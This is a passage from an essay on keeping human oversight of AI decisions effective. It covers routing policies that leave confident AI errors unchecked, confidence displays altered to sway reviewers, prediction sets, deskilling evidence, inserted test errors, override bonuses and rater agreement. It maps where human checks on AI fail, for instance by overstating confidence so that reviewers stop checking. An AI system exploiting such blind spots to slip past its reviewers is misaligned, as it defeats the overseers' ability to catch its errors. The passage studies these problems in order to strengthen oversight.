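Under the most accurate policy, nobody looks at the AI's confident errors, so the catch rate on them is zero. By a rough calculation from the published figures, these are nearly a third of all its errors. GPT-4o was wrong on 267 of every 1,000 statements. The policy sent people about 455 of the 1,000, including roughly 185 of those errors, which left about 80 that nobody checked.

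Agarwal and colleagues also used their curve to project results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, the model alone was right on 86.4 per cent of statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9 per cent of the statements but raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely better than the AI. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

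By the same rough calculation, between 80 and 90 of this model's 136 errors per 1,000 would go unexamined. The newer model makes about half as many errors as GPT-4o, but about as many of them would escape any human check. (Some are not real errors. The researchers examined 20 cases where the model disagreed with the reference label, and in 12 the label was wrong or ambiguous.)

The case for the policy is that people would have lowered accuracy on the cases where the AI was confident. Participants trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. A reviewer who trusts her own search results too much will overturn more right answers than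 wrong ones when the AI is confident. In the discussion that Wharton Human AI Research summarised, Moehring suggested that organisations might automate confident cases and turn people's attention to harder ones.

In the experiment, showing people the AI's estimates cut the time they spent, their web searches and their use of outside sources by 9 to 11 per cent. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 0.5. But their own evidence pointed to the right answer only 0.1 points less often overall. The drop was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements the AI rated below 0.25.

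These results may not carry over to professionals, because the participants were amateurs and Moehring's earlier study of radiologists found no evidence of overconfidence. The experiment also counted every error equally, but the method can handle other goals. A designer who considers some errors worse than others can build that into the curve and will get a different routing rule.

The best policy also left a separate human signal unused. When participants judged without the AI's estimates, their assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. This suggests that people judging this way would have caught a fair share of the AI's confident errors, though they would also have disputed many correct answers. A designer can keep the routing rule and use some of this signal by sending a random sample of confident cases to people who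 judge them without seeing the AI's estimates. In the projection for the newer model, about one automated answer in ten is wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 errors.

Overseers can also control the routing themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes a quiz tournament in which teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and together the teams achieved 79 per cent of the best possible gain. But 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the team had already lost points to wrong answers. These players heard at once when the AI was wrong, whereas a person who never sees the automated cases would have little reason to mute the AI.

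### Confidence figures, honest and altered

A confidence figure can show an overseer where to check most carefully, but only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the quiz tournament, when the human and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent.

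A confidence figure that is correct on average can still mislead someone who knows more than the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a theoretical explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, in which calibrating an AI's confidence only on the data it has is not enough when the person has extra information. For example, software might be right on 80 per cent of the images it marks at 80 per cent confidence, but on far fewer of those where the radiologist knows that an old operation left a scar. The figure would then be wrong for the cases where she has most to add.

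Some researchers have altered the displayed confidence level to get better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had people date paintings, identify cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. Participants answered first, then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would change their answers and by how much, then used it to find the confidence display that should lead to the most accurate final answers.

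If p is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the altered display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)), where A = ln(p / (1 − p))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the figure stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 1, 50 per cent confidence appears as 73 per cent, and 80 per cent appears as 92. The best settings overstated confidence, especially when it was low. In a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the altered figures than with the originals.

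This gain, like some others, comes from encouraging people to agree with an accurate adviser. The advice was right about 89 per cent of the time on those two tasks, and the benefits were smaller where it was less accurate. But the formula raises the displayed confidence of both right and wrong advice. It also removes the low figures that people could have used to see which answers most needed checking. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their display could mislead users, said the method was not suitable for practical use, and did not test how people would adapt to it over time.

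If a confidence figure is meant to match the AI's accuracy, an overseer can check it against results. When the AI is right on only half the cases marked 80 per cent, she knows something has gone wrong. If the designer instead tuned the figure for its effect on her, a mismatch may be intentional, so she can't use it to notice that the AI has got worse. The system should at least record the original figure so that an auditor can compare it with results.

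People can learn to correct for an AI's distorted confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, participants accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but 19 per cent in the last ten of 50. By then they also accepted 92 per cent of its right answers. But conditions were unusually good for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very clearly, and participants got feedback after every trial. Someone overseeing an AI that is rarely wrong may see few errors and hear about them months later, if at all. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the rule.

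Exaggeration may help only until people learn what the exaggerated figures really mean. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect for their fact-checkers. A designer who assumed that people would always take the figures at face value would show every estimate of 0.75 or more as certain, and would expect 74.7 per cent accuracy. But if participants learned what the figures meant, accuracy would be 73.3 per cent, slightly below the 73.5 per cent achieved with unexaggerated figures. Participants would correct for the exaggeration, but they could no longer tell an estimate of 0.75 from one of 0.99.

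What a display shows can also affect how people later judge without the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. During practice, they saw the output of an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to certainty, and a third saw only its answers. When participants later worked alone, only the group that had seen the original probabilities was better calibrated than before. That group's calibration error, which is zero for perfect calibration, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because participants gave fewer extreme answers.

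People therefore learned best from the display that understated the AI's confidence, while in the study by Vodrahalli and his colleagues, people made the most accurate immediate decisions when the display overstated it. A designer who wants both learning and immediate accuracy will have to compromise. Better calibration might make overseers less likely to overrule an AI on weak evidence, but the experiment did not test whether they would catch more of its errors. All three groups improved in accuracy by about three points, with no clear difference between them.

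### Limiting the answers a person may give

Another way to stop people from overruling a good AI is to limit their choices. The software shows a prediction set, a short list of possible answers, and the person must choose from it. A method called conformal prediction builds the list by scoring every possible answer and keeping those that pass a threshold. Designers set the threshold using cases with known answers, so that the list omits the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 5 per cent.

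Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about blurred photographs from 16 categories. People working alone were right 76 per cent of the time, and the classifier 85 per cent. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could pick "Other" and give any answer. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate across the whole range of useful thresholds, so the option to leave the list led to more wrong answers than it prevented.

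If a photograph shows a bear and the list offers only "dog" and "cat", the person can't answer correctly. A non-empty list always includes the AI's top answer, so when the list omits the correct answer, the AI's top answer is wrong and the person can't correct it. This limits the catch rate. The classifier was wrong on about 15 per cent of photographs. If the lists omit the correct answer 5 per cent of the time, about a third of the classifier's errors are impossible to catch, and if they omit it 10 per cent of the time, about two-thirds are.

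A multi-armed bandit algorithm chose how strict the lists should be. This simple form of reinforcement learning tries several options, records the reward from each, and gradually drops the worse ones. Here each option was a threshold, and the reward was 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers assumed that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. One answer could therefore provide information about many thresholds, which made the search much faster.

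With this reward, the algorithm will favour shorter lists whenever they produce more right answers than they lose, even if the lost answers were the person's catches. A designer who wants to protect the check has to include catches in the reward or limit how many the shorter lists may lose.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, showed how to set such a limit. They count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Under the same assumption about shorter lists,

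harm = P(person right alone and truth missing from the list)

A designer can estimate this from blind judgments before anyone uses the lists, which is another reason to run a baseline study. Every harmful case is also an AI error that the person would have caught, so limiting harm also limits lost catches. If the AI is wrong on 15 per cent of cases, allowing harm in 1 per cent of all cases can lower q0 by at most about seven points. In the researchers' tests, the lists that produced the highest accuracy caused harm in more than 1 per cent of cases. Any list that ruled out some answers caused at least a little harm.

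### Explanations and the default-judgment study

An explanation protects the catch rate only if it helps people spot bad advice. Fok and Weld argue that it must let people verify the answer to do this, and a recent study of court work supports their view.

A court may grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each request against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages or tables from the case file. The reviewer can open each citation on the original page.

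The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance. In 18 reviews, the creditor's request was inconsistent with its original complaint. Unaided students noticed this in 61 per cent of the reviews, and assisted students in 94 per cent.

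Assisted students still caught most of the AI's mistakes. Unaided students tended to do slightly better on those cases, which is a sign of some over-reliance, but the many errors that the assistant helped students avoid outweighed this loss. An AI that outperforms people can therefore make them more accurate while preserving most of the human check.

Several features of the task may explain the result. Most of the requirements depend on facts in the file, such as the date of the last payment. Finding that date in about 55 pages takes a long time, but checking a highlighted sentence takes seconds. Gains were largest on requirements that involved this kind of search. The assistant also selected its quotations before it wrote a recommendation, and the software discarded any quotation it could not find in the file. A student could therefore trust that a quoted sentence was in the file and concentrate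 on whether it met the requirement.

A quotation can show that a page gives a certain date, but not that no other page contradicts it. If the assistant wrongly reports that a document is missing, there is no passage to check, and the reviewer has to search the file herself. Quotations can also persuade people who don't check them. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, although the presence of quotations did not predict whether the AI was right.

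The students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist of requirements, and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff have about four minutes, so they may be more likely to accept a recommendation without opening the page it cites. But they have more experience than the students, which could help them notice errors. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff still check the citations after months of finding that the assistant is usually right.

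## Train and motivate the people who check, and keep their skills

An overseer who checks an AI carefully in her first week may check less carefully after a year in which it has nearly always been right. Training and pay can speed up this change if they reward only accuracy. She learns from feedback that agreeing is usually correct, has less to gain from working hard when the AI is good, and gets less practice at judging cases herself. A bonus won't restore skills she has lost, so she needs practice as well as a reason to look.

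### What people learn from a reliable machine

In the 1,000-case example, the AI was right on 160 of the 220 cases where the person working alone disagreed with it. If training software shows her the correct answer after each of these cases, she will sensibly conclude that she should disagree less often. Unless the training also helps her tell her good objections from her bad ones, she will give up good ones along with the bad.

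In a classic aviation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system caught a constant share of the faults for some people, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between a low share and a high one. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

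*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes an experiment of this kind with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The constant system caught 14 of them for half its users and 9 for the other half, while the varying system switched between those two levels, so both caught the same number on average. People with the varying system were soon detecting more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant group. Person and machine together also caught more faults when reliability varied. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the varying group.

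Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 faults or 9, which makes it harder to say what people had learned. If they had simply learned how often the system was right, those with the less reliable one should have checked it more. The researchers thought instead that people form an early, fixed view of a system that always behaves the same way. In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Overseers with several duties are therefore at more risk, and removing some of those duties may do more good than warning them about complacency.

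Teaching people about AI in general may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

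### More automation, and what happens when it fails

How much work a machine takes over also matters. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of a system. A version counted as more automated if it did more of a given step, or if it went a step further, for example from diagnosing a patient to recommending a treatment. The analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

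| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, which only some of the six measured. A designer who needs people to cope with failures therefore has some reason to let the AI gather and analyse the evidence but let people choose the action.

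These correlations show how consistently the results pointed one way but not how much performance people lost, because the analysis ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly. Taking over from a broken machine also differs from noticing that a working one has given a wrong answer. The awareness row is closer to the catch rate, since it counts errors such as following wrong advice. In that row, five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

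Most of the participants were students, and researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Automating more of the operators' procedures did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on the study's own measure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had simulated a stuck valve rather than a failure of the software that helped the operators. They also argued that it had few crews and no measure of normal performance, and noted that the operators reported feeling less involved as automation increased. They concluded, fairly, that the question remains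 open for real workplaces.

### When a better AI gives people less reason to work

A person may also check less because checking is tiring and seldom changes anything. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modeled this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an AI finds the best option with probability E. The person finds it with probability e, which rises with her effort, but she would rather avoid effort. Her work makes a difference only when the AI fails, so the better the AI is, the less she works.

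For a simple version, suppose that she and her employer want the same result, that her effort costs e²/2, and that she would find the answer 80 per cent of the time without an AI. Her best choice of effort, and the chance that at least one of them finds the answer, are then

e = 0.8 × (1 − E)  
P(at least one finds it) = E + (1 − E) × e

| AI finds the answer | Person finds the answer | At least one finds it |
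|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 70.0% |
| 75% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 8% | 90.8% |

The employer would do better with the AI that succeeds 20 per cent of the time than with the one that succeeds half the time, and better still with no AI. Only an AI that succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time improves on the person alone. The middle column is also her catch rate, the chance that she finds the answer when the AI has failed. The catch rate keeps falling as the AI improves, even after the total has recovered, so an employer who looks only at the total would welcome the 90 per cent AI without noticing that she would catch almost none of its failures.

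The result depends on how strongly the person's effort responds to the AI. If the AI that succeeds half the time reduced her success rate only from 80 to 67 per cent, at least one of them would find the answer 84 per cent of the time, so the AI would be worth having. Athey and colleagues show that a more reliable AI always helps the employer if effort responds weakly enough, or if the person's aims differ enough from the employer's.

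In the model, people work at least as hard when they have the final say as when the AI does. They work harder still if they dislike what the AI would choose, so an employer might gain from an AI biased against their interests. But this would be a poor way to run a safety check, because the bias adds errors to real decisions. The basic model is also simpler than real life, because its AI makes no recommendation when it fails, so the person never has to notice that a confident answer is wrong.

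In 2022, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his model, a person checks a case only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. Suppose the effort of checking matters to her as much as a tenth of the value of a right answer, and checking always reveals the truth. If the AI is wrong on 12 per cent of cases of a given kind, she checks them all and gets them all right. If the AI improves and is wrong on only 8 per cent, she stops checking and gets 92 per cent right.

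For the experiment he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates by their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each candidate had scored. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI and feedback, then 32 more without feedback. They earned up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly fee.

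Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate made less accurate judgements than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on the applications, opened more of the information in them and were less likely to simply accept the recommendation. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this difference. They did better with the weaker AI, but with an AI that was always right they sometimes overruled recommendations they should have followed.

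An experiment with recruiters, lasting about an hour, measured their effort and accuracy while they had an AI, but not how well they judged without it afterwards. It therefore did not test the claim that recruiters with the better AI became "less skilled in their own judgment", which comes from a popular account by Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. The experiment also shows that paying for accuracy does not keep people checking, since every recruiter had the same accuracy bonus.

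Later work suggests that the loss can be small. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI's estimates were confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own evidence. The researchers found that the benefit of precise information outweighed the lost effort. They contrast this with both earlier studies, which found that an employer may do better to withhold some of the AI's information. The difference may lie in the task. Someone who ends a web search slightly early may already have found the decisive page, whereas a recruiter who never opens part of an application can't use what is in it. Before choosing a weaker AI to make people put in more effort, a designer should therefore measure what they find as well as how long they look.

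### Whether endoscopists lost skill in Poland

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

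Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The result was much the same after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding.

The researchers did not assign the two periods at random. Between them, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. They may also have differed in unrecorded ways. The records also left out how long the endoscopists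 spent looking, which might have shown whether they had begun to hurry.

Endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided before it arrived, though this difference could be chance. Trials usually find that such software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the fall in detection has nothing to do with skill. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the endoscopists had become worse, but their data can't show which is right. They add that if skills did decline, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in them have been weakened by using it on other days.

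The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Groups that start high partly by luck tend to fall back, which could explain the unevenness, though not by itself the overall decline. The missed growths may have been mostly minor, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

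Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If the AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely to have reduced their attention, which would be easier to restore than a lost skill. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off.

The Polish study still has no good replication. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of lost skill, although he did not try to list every study. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called research by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. An organisation has enough reason to monitor how its staff perform without AI, but not enough to assume that their performance will fall.

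### Practice without the AI

Regular practice without the AI may not be enough to keep people's skills. In the second period of the Polish study, the endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47 per cent, with the software off. If the decline was real, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Nobody gave them special feedback on those days or told them what they had missed.

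The 1992 aviation report is more encouraging. In another experiment, 18 people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then did it by hand again, repeating the cycle four times. The researchers found no lasting loss when people returned to manual work. But each group had only six people, and the result may not hold after a year of automation.

Practice should therefore include feedback on the correct answers. A radiology department could have each reader judge 50 archived films a month without the AI, then show her the biopsy results. Because her judgments would be blind, the department could also use them to update its estimate of q0. Archived cases take staff time but put no patient at risk. In the 1,000-case example, switching the AI off for 50 live cases would lose about five right answers. If the person already records her own answer before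 seeing the AI's, she gets practice on every case with the AI left on.

### Inserted errors

Airport security software keeps screeners looking for rare threats by projecting the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then revealing that the image was false after the screener responds. An organisation can keep people who check AI answers alert in the same way, by occasionally replacing a correct answer with a known wrong one. The software has to withdraw the false answer before anyone acts on it and keep the case out of any model's training data.

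Inserting errors among the AI's answers gives people a reason to check. In Dell'Acqua's model, if checking takes effort worth 5 per cent of the value of a right answer, an AI that is wrong on 40 cases in 1,000, or 4 per cent, isn't worth checking. Adding 30 cases with inserted errors makes 70 answers in 1,030 wrong, or 6.8 per cent, so checking becomes worthwhile. This works only if the inserted cases count towards the checker's pay or record and the checker can't tell them from the rest.

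They also measure the catch rate without waiting for a biopsy or a complaint. A reviewer who sees five a week would need 20 weeks to reach 100, the number used in the baseline study, so it makes sense to pool a team's results before judging any one person.

The main limit of inserting errors is that people learn to catch the kind that the organisation inserts. Suppose half of the AI's real errors are obvious and half are subtle, but all the inserted ones are obvious. After some months, a reviewer may catch 90 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. Her catch rate would then be 90 per cent on the inserted errors but 55 per cent on the real ones. Taking the inserted errors from an archive of the AI's own mistakes helps, as does changing them when the AI is updated. But an archive contains only errors that somebody has found, so it will underrepresent those that people and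 the AI both miss. Reserving one type of error for tests would show whether people's vigilance extends beyond the types they have practised on.

Inserting wrong answers often may also make checkers too suspicious. An organisation should also insert some correct answers of the same kinds and count how many the checker wrongly rejects. Otherwise, it may raise q0 only by making her reject more answers, right or wrong.

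### Accountability for how people decide

Overseers who are judged only by results can safely keep a good record by copying a good AI. An organisation can instead ask them to show how they reached a decision: which parts of the file they opened, what evidence they relied on and whether they looked for anything against the AI's answer. Sánchez cites a recommendation from Sokol's writing on professional ethics that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice beyond the fact that the AI gave it, and should record that reason.

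Many systems ask for a reason only when someone overrides the AI. If writing the reason takes two minutes and agreeing takes one click, the process discourages dissent. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of agreements as well would make the effort more equal without doubling the paperwork.

Logs can support this kind of accountability. Dell'Acqua recorded which sections of each application recruiters opened, and a hospital could similarly record whether a radiologist viewed areas that the software had not marked. But people can open a page without reading it, and they will if they are judged by the log. Logs are most useful for finding cases where someone could not have checked, such as when someone approved a file before opening it, but they can't prove that the other checks were good.

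### Pay for correct overrides

Pay can make dissent worthwhile or foolish. When the person in the 1,000-case example disagrees with the AI, she is right 60 times in 220, or 27 per cent of the time. Suppose one scheme pays her $1 for each right decision. A second pays the same, plus a $3 bonus whenever she correctly overrides the AI. Her expected pay for a typical disagreement is

| | If she accepts the AI's answer | If she overrides it |
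|---|---|---|
| $1 per right decision | $0.73 | $0.27 |
| $1 per right decision, plus $3 per correct override | $0.73 | $1.09 |

Under the first scheme, an override pays only if she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. With a bonus of B dollars, it pays whenever the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than

1 / (2 + B)

With a $3 bonus, this is 20 per cent. If missing an AI error is k times as serious as overturning a right answer, a bonus of k − 1 dollars gives her the same priorities as the organisation. A $3 bonus is therefore right when missing an AI error is four times as serious.

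The bonus also affects whether she looks at all. Over 1,000 cases, copying the AI earns her $900 under either scheme. Under the first, the tuned decisions in the example earn $907, which is less than a cent more per case. Under the second, her tuned decisions and her blind ones both earn about $980, or roughly eight cents more per case than copying. She will still copy if that isn't worth the effort of a proper look.

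Too large a bonus has the opposite effect. With an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, a bonus above $8 would make it profitable to override every case without looking. With a $3 bonus, the same happens if the AI's accuracy falls below 80 per cent. An organisation can limit the damage by having a second reviewer check overrides before they take effect, and by lowering the bonus if the first reviewer's overrides are right no more often than they would be by chance.

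Someone also has to know which overrides were correct. If the judge is a colleague who has seen the AI's answer, the scheme may reward agreement with the AI. Paying raters for agreeing with one another may do the same when they share the AI's errors. It is safer to base the bonus on inserted errors and on a random sample of cases with an independent reference standard. The sample has to include cases the AI got right, so that mistaken overrides reduce the checker's bonus. If the organisation can check only one case in 20, it can pay 20 times as much for each of those and nothing extra for the rest, as long as nobody can tell in advance which cases will count.

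## Write rater instructions and settle disagreements between raters

Laboratories usually can't check a rater's choice between two chatbot answers against a later result, the way a hospital can check a radiologist's reading against a biopsy. Instead, they judge raters largely by how often they agree with researchers, other raters or an answer key. Detailed instructions raise that agreement and give the reward model more consistent labels to learn from, but they can also lead every rater to overlook the same faults.

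### How laboratories make rater guidelines

A project usually runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers draft rules and add examples that they have labelled themselves.
2. Raters label a trial batch.
3. The researchers calculate how often raters agree with one another and with the researchers.
4. Raters and researchers hold a calibration meeting to discuss the cases that divided them.
5. The researchers rewrite the rules that caused confusion.
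6. They retrain or drop raters who still disagree with the rest, and start the main batch.

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, researchers gave the data company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. They found that many pairs of answers had no clear winner and that low agreement made quality harder to control. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters whose labels had trained it. A good score would show that the model had learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their ratings captured what mattered.

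OpenAI chose its raters more carefully for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI measured how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent on each test. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. The selection therefore favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. But OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, so that the team as a whole could recognise a wider range of sensitive speech.

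The researchers kept changing the instructions as they gave raters feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure. OpenAI has also had a public standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, since 2024. It uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and has revised it substantially. For one revision, OpenAI collected views from more than 1,000 people and turned their disagreements with the document into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Such public input can improve a rule, but raters who then apply the rule still have to look for what it specifies.

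Google tells the external raters who assess its search results, of whom there are about 16,000, not to base ratings on their own opinions or preferences, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the full rules. Raters should represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for, and they must pass a test on the guidelines.

### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can look impressive when a fault is rare, because two raters who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

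kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for a rare fault and another 100 for a common one. Each rater flags 10 answers in the first batch and 50 in the second.

| | Rare fault | Common fault |
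|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag it | 5 | 45 |
| Only one flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags it | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

For the rare fault, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 for two flags plus 0.9 × 0.9 for two passes, or 0.82. For more than two raters, Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over all pairs and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each label.

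Neither version measures whether the labels are correct. If a laboratory told raters always to choose the shorter answer, kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would show only which answer was shorter. In a less extreme case, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Given a thorough answer with a false detail and a thin but accurate one, raters following the training rule would tend to choose the thorough answer, and raters following the evaluation rule would tend to choose the accurate one. Kappa could be high in both groups because the raters in each group share a rule.

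A rule can also make raters pay less attention to faults it doesn't cover. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. The guidelines describe 60 of the faults, and nobody foresaw the other 40.

| | Rater using her own judgment | Rater following detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 60 faults the rules describe | 36 | 54 |
| Caught, of the 40 faults the rules omit | 24 | 4 |
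| Caught in total | 60 | 58 |

The overall catch rate hardly changes, and agreement between raters would probably rise. But the raters now find mostly the faults that the researchers already knew about, and software could perhaps be trained to find those too. An auditor can check for this by inserting some faults that the guidelines don't mention and calculating q0 for them separately.

### Prescribing a standard or asking for the rater's own view

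Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone who collects labels should decide in advance whether to discourage raters' personal views (the prescriptive approach) or invite them (the descriptive approach). They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

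| Group | What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question asking whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question asking whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

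The control group shows that the detailed guidelines accounted for the higher agreement. People given only a formal question and a short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Kappa corrects for chance, which alone would have produced agreement of about 67 per cent, not far below the observed 73.9 per cent.

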